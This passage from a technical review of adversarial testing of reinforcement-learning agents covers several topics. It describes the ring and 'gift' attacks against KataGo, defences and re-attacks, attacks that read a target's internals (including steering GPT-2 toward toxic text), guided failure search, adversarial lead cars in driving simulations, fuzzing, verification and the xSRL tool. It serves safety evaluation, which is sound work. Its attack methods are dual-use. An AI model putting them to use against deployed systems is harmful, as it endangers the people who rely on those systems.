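Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and are too close to show a difference, but the fall from 97.3% is clear.

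This attack policy beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to human amateurs. It must therefore be exploiting a blind spot specific to KataGo rather than winning as a stronger Go player would. Training it took a lot of compute, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it from the game records and then played without computer help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. On a public Go server, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo program after giving it nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

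The trained attack policy transfers less well to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a person can learn to exploit the weakness in several programs, so it can't be an accident of one network's weights.

### Three defences, attacked again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attack policy won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack policy further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

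*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. The second defence alternated between training an attack policy and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design leads the network to learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

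Each defence was attacked with newly trained policies. The table includes one further result from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the 27% at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | New attack | Target's visits | Attack policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
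| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, continued from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from recapturing, which brings a dead enemy group back to life. It is the only attack here that doesn't use a ring.

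The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attack policies from earlier rounds, and the separately trained attack almost stopped working once KataGo searched more. Finding new attacks during those rounds took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. But KataGo didn't learn that rings in general can be captured. The new attacks differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and a person who can defend against one can usually defend against the others.

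The transformer was vulnerable too, so Tseng and colleagues reject the convolutional design as the cause and suspect self-play. An agent that only plays copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

Another result suggests that self-play can't be the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The original attack policy then played each network 720 times, from openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and in 24% against the network that combined convolutional and transformer layers. Perhaps networks trained either way are vulnerable because rings are rare in both human games and self-play.

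The lower figure is weak evidence of how the mixed network would fare against an attack trained to beat it. The original attack policy won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits, but a version trained further against that transformer won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

### From a lost game to a broken safety rule

These attacks all made agents lose, whether at a race or a board game. Neither the runner nor KataGo had a safety constraint, and nobody measured safety violations, so we can't use the win rates to estimate how often another player could make a safe agent break its rules.

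The results show that excellent average performance can hide a severe weakness. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits the average cost over the situations that come up in training, so a car could meet its cost limit and still fail badly in a particular situation, as KataGo did with the ring. KataGo was also confident when it was wrong. The same network chose its moves and judged its position, and both went wrong together. A cost critic trained alongside a policy could likewise fail in the same situations as the policy, and a safety check that relied on the critic would then not be triggered.

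A developer can easily adapt the method by rewarding the attack policy for the target's cost instead of for a win. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, rewards its attack policy for the robot's safety failures because an attacker that only minimises the robot's reward may stop improving. Agents that aren't the target's opponents can also attack it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses neutral agents that share the target's environment, and other researchers have used attack policies to drive cars in simulated traffic.

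A successful attack is harder to interpret in driving than in Go, though. As with a replaced action, a violation doesn't prove that the target was at fault, because a determined driver can ram even a perfect driver. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason, noting that even the best policy may be exploitable in cooperative settings like driving.

One remedy is to compare the target with a person. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program human-robust if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. A self-driving car could similarly be judged by whether a competent driver in its place would have avoided the collision.

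Another approach is to restrict the attacker. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the attack policy to be a best response to some possible partner, so its behaviour must make sense for its own goals in at least one situation. In driving, for example, if crashing lowers the attacker's reward, this rules out deliberate ramming but still allows an abrupt merge that would be sensible if the car behind were likely to brake. Failures found this way are more informative because they could happen with ordinary drivers.

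### Reading the target's internal state

Training an attack policy can take a long time, because it has to discover the target's habits by playing against it. A developer can speed this up by letting the attack policy look inside the target. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this in a simulated football game, in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 target agents and then attacked each one with four kinds of attack policy. All four saw the pitch, and three also received information from the target's network at every step:

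- One saw the probabilities of the target's possible actions and its estimate of future reward. The probabilities show what the target is about to do. The estimate helps the attacker to judge its own prospects, which are roughly the opposite.
- One saw the activations in the last layer of the target's network, which summarise how the target represents the situation.
- One saw all of this information.

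All three did better than the attack policy that saw only the pitch, both early in training and at the end. The two that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the ordinary attack policy did after 50 million.

This tenfold saving mainly helps developers, who can normally see inside the target. But the attack policy also reads the target's network during the match, so some of its advantage may come from predicting the target's actions rather than exploiting weaknesses. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Before patching a failure found this way, a developer should check whether an opponent without such access could also cause it.

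Internal access helped less in two other experiments by Casper and colleagues. In one, they trained attack policies to alter the internal activations of GPT-2, an early language model, so that it produced toxic text. Policies that could see the activations learned faster, but the others had caught up by the end of training. In the other, they used attacks to train a simulated running robot to be more robust, and giving the attacker access to the robot's network brought no clear improvement. So far, their evidence supports using internal access to find weaknesses faster, but not to fix them.

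An attacker without this access can instead try to predict the target's actions. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) train a model to imitate the target while training the attack policy. They found that retraining the target against these attacks also made it more resistant to attack policies produced by other algorithms. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker has access to the target's observations but not its network, and concentrates on moments when a poor action by the target would matter most.

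*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for weaknesses without training an attacker. It searches directly for a varied set of game situations in which a policy plays badly. This is faster than training an attack policy, but an opponent may not be able to bring about the situations it finds.

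## Do attacks find failures that ordinary testing misses?

Developers usually test a trained agent by running it in many randomly chosen situations and counting the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, the chance that N random episodes contain no failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, a tester needs to run about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For example, an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes needs about 300,000 test episodes. A tester who runs only 10,000 will see no failure about nine times out of ten.

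N random episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3/N. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show that its car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

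### Learning from weaker agents

An attack can look for failures more cleverly, but it has to learn where they are, and an agent that almost never fails provides few examples. Uesato and colleagues get their examples from the agent's own past, since it failed far more often early in its training. Their method has three steps:

1. During training, they record how each episode started, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
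2. They train a network, f, to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. They draw a batch of ordinary starting situations, run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat with new batches until it fails.

The prediction takes far less time than an episode, so the tester can discard most starts. The method doesn't tamper with the agent's readings or actions, and it draws every start from the same source as ordinary tests. Random testing could therefore find the same failures, given enough time.

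Uesato and colleagues tried the search on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drives on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, a humanoid robot has to stay standing from a random starting pose and fails if it falls. The table gives the median number of episodes across five agents, along with typical times.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
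| Episodes to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search, including training f | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a random test with a 95% chance of catching even one failure would have taken more episodes than the training.

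A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that led to failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But replay found no failures for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle all the starting conditions that had made it fail in training, but it still fell from others.

The guided search works only if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions did. The predictions can be far too high, as long as they rank the starts correctly. However, the search may miss a weakness that appears late in training. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by training the predictor on a surrogate agent, then continually correcting it with results from the real one.

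### From failures to a failure rate

A search that picks the most dangerous starting states shows that an agent can fail, but not how often it would fail in normal use. Importance sampling estimates that rate by testing dangerous starting states more often than they normally occur and giving each failure from them less weight.

Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes once in 1,000 episodes on those tracks and never on the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 random episodes, a tester would expect only 0.1 crashes. If the tester runs half of the episodes on hairpin tracks instead, they should see about 5 crashes. Hairpins are then 50 times as common as in random testing, so each crash counts as 0.02 of a crash, and the estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

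In general, if start x normally comes up with probability p(x) and the tester picks it with probability q(x), the estimate from n episodes is

estimate = (1/n) Σ cₜ · p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)

Here cₜ is 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, because q cancels out. With f\*(x) as the true chance of failure from start x,

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x) = Σ p(x) · f\*(x) = the true failure rate

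This holds for any q that gives a nonzero probability to every start from which the agent might fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f\*(x). If two starts are equally likely under p, and one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, it should therefore be tested only 10 times as often. The square root appears because later chance events, which the tester can't control, also affect the outcome. In practice, the tester has to use the prediction f in place of f\*.

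An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the car also crashes once in 100,000 episodes on tracks without hairpins, which raises the true rate to about 1 in 50,000. The tester has a 95% chance of seeing no crash in the 5,000 episodes on those tracks, which would leave the estimate near 1 in 100,000. If such a crash occurs, it counts 99 times as much as a hairpin crash and raises the estimate to about 1 in 4,800. If the predictor misses one kind of failure, the estimate will therefore usually make the agent look safer than it is.

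Uesato and colleagues checked their failure-rate estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, their method needed 750 driving episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. But they suggest that the predictor missed no large group of failures in either task. As a precaution, a tester can run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

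Rare failures also make it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. In an earlier version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues report that random testing typically selected a version that failed once in 30,000 episodes, while their method selected one that failed once in 100,000. The last version saved in training failed once in 50,000, so taking that one would have been better than choosing by random testing.

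### A lead car that causes crashes

Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode starts. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) uses an attack policy that acts throughout the episode. The target network controls a car on a simulated highway and tries to stay two seconds behind the car in front. The attack policy attacks it by driving the front car, much as KataGo's opponents attacked it by playing legal moves.

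One target network was trained by imitation learning, which copies examples of driving, and the other by reinforcement learning. Each had already driven for ten hours in simulation, without a collision, behind a lead car whose manoeuvres, including emergency ones, were designed by hand. The imitation network looked safer because it never came closer than 23.8 metres to the lead car, while the other came within 7.8 metres.

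The attack policy's reward at each step is

min(1/t_h, 100)

where t_h is the time gap, the distance between the cars divided by the follower's speed. A gap of 2 seconds earns 0.5 and a gap of 0.1 seconds earns 10. The attack policy can therefore learn from near misses, long before it causes its first collision.

Kuutti and colleagues wanted collisions that were the tested car's fault. In an earlier study by Behzadan and Munir, an attacker had rammed its target from behind at high speed, which the target could hardly avoid. In the new tests, the attacker is always in front, so when they collide, the tested car runs into it. The attacker can't brake harder than 6 m/s² or accelerate faster than 2 m/s², has to keep within a set speed range, and can't alter the tested car's readings. The table shows the average number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 episodes, each lasting up to five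 minutes.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 (range used to train both networks) | 487 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 800 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644 | 2.0 |

The tests covered 100,000 episodes, half for each network, with five runs for each combination. The imitation network had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement-learning network had 16, which reverses the ranking from the hand-designed tests.

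The collisions also revealed a fault in the imitation network. It accelerated whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the lead car was braking and the follower was already going much faster. In one training run, the attack policy learned to speed up and slow down repeatedly until the follower was approaching fast, and then brake as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both cars down, accelerated away, and braked once the follower sped up to catch up. Each run tended to settle on a single strategy, so a developer who trains only one attack policy may see only one way to trigger a fault.

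The imitation network crashed in 22% of its episodes, but this is not an estimate of how often it would crash on a real highway because, unlike ordinary drivers, the attack policy trained for thousands of episodes to cause rear-end collisions. The percentage also depends on how long the attack policy trained, since it includes the early episodes, before the policy had learned anything useful.

The results don't show that the attack finds crashes faster than the earlier hand-designed tests. The attack ran for about 4,000 simulated hours against each network, while those tests ran for ten. Against the imitation network, the first collision came after an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, depending on the speed range, or roughly 20 to 86 hours of driving, so ten hours of the attack would probably have found nothing either. The attack's advantage is that it kept improving without anyone having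 to think of the next manoeuvre.

The reinforcement-learning network crashed only when the lead car could exceed 30 m/s, which is outside the network's training range. Its 25,000 episodes without a collision at lower speeds are encouraging, but the 3/N rule doesn't apply to them because they weren't random samples of normal driving. A better attack policy might also have caused a crash at those speeds.

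### Likely failures and avoidable ones

Kuutti and colleagues' limits rule out impossible driving, but the attacker is not penalized for behaving strangely within them. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes an attack policy that chooses disturbances at each step, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred, and the attack policy's reward depends on both.

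For example, one route to a collision might need a single event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Another might need three independent events with a probability of 1 in 10 each, or 1 in 1,000 together. The search should prefer the second route, which is more likely. To score a route one step at a time, it can add the logarithms of the probabilities, because the route with the highest sum also has the highest product.

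*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. Their results, including a comparison with the existing warning system, became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars and reports that an attack policy trained by deep reinforcement learning finds failures that are more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, with less effort.

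A likely failure isn't necessarily the tested system's fault. Kuutti and colleagues object that in most of the car collisions found this way, the pedestrian was to blame. A developer who tried to fix such collisions might make the car brake for everyone near the kerb and leave its real faults alone. Ranking failures by likelihood also depends on the probabilities assumed for the disturbances. Even the most likely route to failure may account for only a small part of the total risk if there are thousands of less likely routes. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues therefore treat finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the total probability of failure as separate tasks.

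Attacks can also find failures in easy situations, which are harder to excuse. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view and do about as well as people on average. By searching over wall layouts, they found simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents failed in the same mazes, including some with very different networks. This suggests a gap in the agents' shared training, perhaps a type of maze that the maze generator seldom produced, more than a quirk of one network.

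### Fuzzing against random testing

Software testers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. To fuzz a trained agent, a tester generates starting conditions, such as the terrain, the weather or the positions of other cars, often by altering conditions that seemed promising in earlier tests. Many fuzzers use the agent's reward as a guide, since a low reward may mean a failure is close.

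Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with plain random testing. They gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every test five times. The tasks included MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, where a car drives through simulated city traffic. In MountainCar and CARLA, failing to finish in time also counts as a "crash".

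| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spends no time deciding what to test next. Guidance helped more in CARLA, where 12 hours allowed only about 2,000 tests, but MDPFuzz's results there varied widely between repeats. Many of its crashes were also alike. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the start or the path differs at all. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by the car's behaviour, MDPFuzz had found 2 groups and random testing about 6. A developer looking for distinct faults might therefore learn more from random testing, even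 though it found fewer crashes.

The fuzzers rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions. Each one missed most of the crashes the others found, so a developer gains by running several.

To exclude starts from which no agent could succeed, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same test. But this check also excludes any crash caused by a fault that the two policies share. It could have excluded Ruderman and colleagues' simple mazes, for example, because other agents failed in them too.

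These agents failed in 1% to 7% of random tests, so their failures weren't rare. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) used agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and measured how many tests each method needed to find the first failure. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with each agent's failures per 100,000 random tests in brackets.

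| Method | Cart Pole (226) | Lunar Lander (164) | Mountain Car (56) | Humanoid (112) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, random testing beat all four existing guided methods. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide a fuzzer toward failures. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the region where the agent fails, and MDPFuzz found a failure after only 96 tests.

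Lin, Meng and Zheng propose the method in the last row, which does not use the reward. A person first says which starting states should be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting fast. The method tests those first, then repeatedly adds tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones. It needs a good guess about what is hard, and in Mountain Car the guess was slightly off, which helps to explain why MDPFuzz did better there. On the humanoid, the method's lead over some other methods was small enough to be due to chance.

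G-Model's result in Mountain Car shows that a test that finds no failures can be misleading. In 19 of its 20 runs, G-Model carried out 100,000 tests without finding a failure, although random testing needed only about 2,000 on average to find one. The same result from 100,000 random tests would have suggested a failure rate below about 3 in 100,000, but the true rate was 56 in 100,000. G-Model tends to concentrate on the edges of the range of starting states, and this agent failed nearer the middle.

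### Checking every input

A search that finds no failures proves that an agent is safe only if the search covers every possibility. Formal verification does this for small networks by calculating what the network does over whole ranges of inputs at once.

As an invented example, suppose a policy obeys a safety rule whenever this margin is positive, for a sensor reading x between 0 and 1:

margin = max(0, 2x − 1) − x + 0.45

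The verifier works out the lowest and highest values each term can take over a range and adds them up. If the result is always positive, the range is safe, and if it is always negative, the range is unsafe. Otherwise the verifier splits the range and tries again.

| Range of x | Bounds on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.55 to 1.45 | Undecided, so split |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.45 | Safe |
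| 0.46 to 0.5 | −0.05 to −0.01 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 to 1 | −0.35 to 0.85 | Undecided, so split |

The bounds are too wide at first because the calculation combines the two terms' extreme values even though they occur at different readings. With enough splitting, the verifier finds that the policy breaks the rule between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10% of the range. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) call this share the Adversarial Rate in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

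Corsi and colleagues tested it on agents trained to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. Four sensors report obstacles in the neighbouring cells, and the agent's reading of its own position is slightly noisy. The safety rule forbids moving towards an obstacle that a sensor has detected. They ran each of 25 trained agents for about 120,000 actions, and none ever collided. The verifier nevertheless proved that all of them would break the rule for some inputs. The average Adversarial Rate was between 0.05% and 0.09%, depending on the random seed used in training.

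If an agent met every input equally often, 120,000 actions would include 60 or more of these unsafe inputs. The absence of collisions suggests that the agents seldom reach them in normal operation. The Adversarial Rate is the share of possible inputs that are unsafe, so it is a poor guide to how often agents meet them. To see whether the unsafe inputs mattered, Corsi and colleagues started episodes close to them. The agents collided in about 1% to 2% of those episodes.

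The effect was larger for a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser distance readings. It normally collided in 1% to 2% of runs, but in 17% to 23% when it started near its own unsafe inputs. When it started near the unsafe inputs of a separately trained robot, it collided no more often than usual. In the grid task, the unsafe regions moved during the last stage of training, even though the agents' performance hardly changed.

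This seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues' method, which relies on an agent's failures staying similar as it trains. The two studies may be looking at different kinds of weakness. An awkward starting pose is hard for any version of the humanoid, so old failures predict new ones. In the grid task, every cell is equally hard by design, so the remaining errors come mostly from chance details of one network's weights, and a developer could expect them to be a poor guide to later failures.

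Verification becomes very slow as networks grow. The basic networks in these tests had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each, far smaller than those in most current agents. Verification also covers only the rules someone has written down. In the grid task, a few rules about single moves cover every possible collision, so an Adversarial Rate of zero would mean the agent can never collide. The wheeled robot moves continuously and sees only part of its surroundings, so Corsi and colleagues could check only a limited set of rules. A robot that passed them all could still hit something.

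## How does a developer get from a successful attack to the cause of the failure?

A successful attack gives the developer an episode in which the agent failed. The developer needs to know why it failed before repairing it, because different causes need different repairs. Better sensors or filtering might help if a distorted reading led the policy to an unsafe action, but if the reward favours that action, more training will only make the agent choose it more reliably.

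Shefin and colleagues designed xSRL to combine an attack, a picture of the agent's behaviour and a patch. Their main test uses Navigation 2, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The target agent learned the task through soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard training method, and has no safety mechanism of its own.

### The xSRL loop

A developer who uses xSRL goes through these steps:

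1. Record 500 episodes of the trained agent.
2. Train two critics on the recordings, one for future reward and one for future cost, or "risk". This doesn't require access to the policy's weights.
3. Group similar states and draw a graph. Each node is a group of states with a short English label and an average predicted reward and risk. Each arrow is an action, with the probability that it leads to the next node.
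4. Mark the states in which the policy's own action has a predicted risk above a threshold.
5. Run another 500 episodes. In a chosen share of the marked states, replace the agent's action with one from AdvEx-RL's attack policy.
6. Draw a new graph from the attacked episodes and compare it with the first.
7. Add a shield, which replaces any action whose predicted risk is too high with one from a separate safety policy. Then attack again and draw a third graph, which also shows whether the task policy or the safety policy made most of the decisions at each node.

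Suppose the first graph has a node labelled "just left of the obstacle". From there the agent nearly always turns upward to go around the obstacle, and the predicted risk is 0.1. In the second graph, the main arrow from that node leads into the obstacle, and the risk is 0.8. The developer learns that a wrong turn at this spot is likely to end in a collision. Real graphs may not match this neatly, because each comes from a different set of episodes.

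The risk critic learns by making its estimate for each step agree with the cost of that step plus its estimate for the next one:

Q_risk(s, a) ≈ c(s, a) + γ · Q_risk(s′, a′)

The training formula that Shefin and colleagues print lacks the cost term c(s, a). Without this term, a critic that predicted zero risk everywhere would have no error. The same group printed the complete formula in a later paper, *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025).

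### The attack and the patches

In their introduction, Shefin and colleagues report that the attack reduced the agent's safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. This is hard to check because their evaluation lists attack rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100%, and gives the safety scores only as curves in a figure. They use a 50% attack to test the accuracy of the graphs, but report no safety score for it. It is also unclear whether the 72% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points, though the difference is small if the agent was safe to begin with. A score of 95% would fall to 27% if the drop is relative and to 23% if it is in percentage points.

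The attack rate is the share of states in the high-risk nodes that are attacked, so a 50% attack may change far fewer than half of the agent's actions. The main experiments don't include an attack on the same number of randomly chosen states, which would show how much the graph helps the attacker.

Shefin and colleagues then compared the SAC agent with three safer ones. Two were the same agent with an added safety policy, one from AdvEx-RL and the other from a method called RRL-MF. The third, SQRL, learned its task and its safety constraints together, so it is a different agent rather than a patched version of the first. The attack harmed the unprotected SAC agent most and the AdvEx-RL version least. But AdvEx-RL trains its safety policy to behave as differently as possible from an attack policy like the one in this test, so the comparison favours it.

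### How accurate are the graphs?

To check the graphs, Shefin and colleagues ran each agent for about 2,000 steps. They measured how often the graph predicted the agent's action, how often it identified which policy had chosen the action, and how far its risk and reward values were from the agent's. They report these differences relative to the scale of the values, and average all results over five graphs.

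| Agent | Risk error | Reward error | Action correct | Choice of policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no attack | 44.5% | 30.4% | 63.4% | – |
| SAC, 50% attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 42.8% | – |
| SAC with AdvEx-RL | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
| SAC with RRL-MF | 48.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 94.7% |
| SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | 32.4% | – |

The introduction gives the risk error as less than 33.5%, even under attack, but only the AdvEx-RL version has an error that low. For the unprotected agent, whose weaknesses the developer is trying to find, the error is above 43% with or without an attack. For the three safer agents, the graph predicts the wrong action about two-thirds of the time, so a developer who uses it to check a patch could easily be misled.

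RRL-MF's 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because the task policy chose most of that agent's actions. A graph that always predicted "task policy" could score well. The risk error is the difference between two sets of estimates, so even an error of zero would not show that the predicted risk matched the real number of collisions.

### What 270 people understood

Shefin and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help people. They divided 270 students and online participants into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanations and three protected agents. The first explanation gave only the predicted reward and risk at particular steps. The second was a policy graph from CAPS, the group's earlier tool, without those values. The third was xSRL's policy graph, which includes them.

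Participants watched videos of the agent with and without an attack and a patch. They predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, explained why, and judged whether it would reach the goal safely. Finally, they picked the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. The last column below combines the results for the three agents.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
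|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Plain graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

xSRL helped no more than the plain graph for unprotected agents, which matter most for debugging because the developer starts with an agent that fails. For protected agents, xSRL's lead was 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. In the AdvEx-RL groups, 25 of 30 people picked the safer agent with the plain graph, compared with 21 of 30 with xSRL. The results mainly show that a graph helps people more than isolated numbers do, although Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL is the most effective of the three.

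For the agent with RRL-MF, participants reportedly answered 78.9% of the questions correctly with xSRL and 40.2% with the plain graph, but the second figure is probably a misprint. Each group gave 90 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 comes to 40.2%. The plain graph's overall score of 73.7% implies about 67.8% for this group.

None of the questions asked participants to locate a fault or choose a repair. Shefin and colleagues suggest that people could pick the safer agent because the graphs show whether an agent reaches its goal. Picking an agent this way takes much less understanding than finding out why one failed.

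### Where a mistake is dangerous and why an agent would make it

xSRL's attack replaces the agent's actions, so a collision doesn't show that the policy would make the same mistake. The second graph mixes the agent's behaviour with the attacker's. To study the policy's own mistakes, a developer could draw the graph from episodes in which the policy still chooses every action, such as those from an observation attack.

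The rule for marking states is also too simple. It marks a state if the policy's own action looks risky, so, like adaptive MAD, it can miss a narrow bridge that the agent usually crosses well. It also marks states where no action could help. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these cases with a decision tree, a series of simple questions that sorts states into four categories:

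- In a safe state, every action is acceptable.
- In a critical state, some actions are too risky.
- In a dangerous state, every action is too risky, but the agent has not yet broken the safety rule.
- In an unsafe state, it already has.

If an agent fails from a critical state, its choice there may have been the mistake. If it fails from a dangerous state, the developer should look for an earlier mistake. The method needs a model of the environment to calculate these risks.

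Another weakness of xSRL is that it uses the same risk critic to choose the states to attack, annotate the graph and trigger the shield. If the critic underestimates the risk of a state, the attack skips that state, the graph shows it as safe and the shield stays off. Attacking a random sample of the states that the critic rates as safe would be a useful check.

Le and colleagues look for failures that the graph misses. They first pass the graph to Storm, a program that calculates the probabilities of different paths through it. Storm might check whether the agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state at least 95% of the time. If the agent doesn't, Storm returns a path that breaks the rule. In one example from Navigation 2, the path runs from the start past the left side of a risky area and then into it.

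If Storm finds no such path, the agent may still fail in situations missing from the recordings. Le and colleagues therefore start a further search from the riskiest recorded states, and alter familiar states to make them less like the recordings. But this search counts a "violation" whenever the critic's predicted risk passes a threshold, and the altered states may be impossible to reach. A developer should therefore replay each reported failure in the simulator before trying to explain it.

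### An agent with separate values for safety and progress

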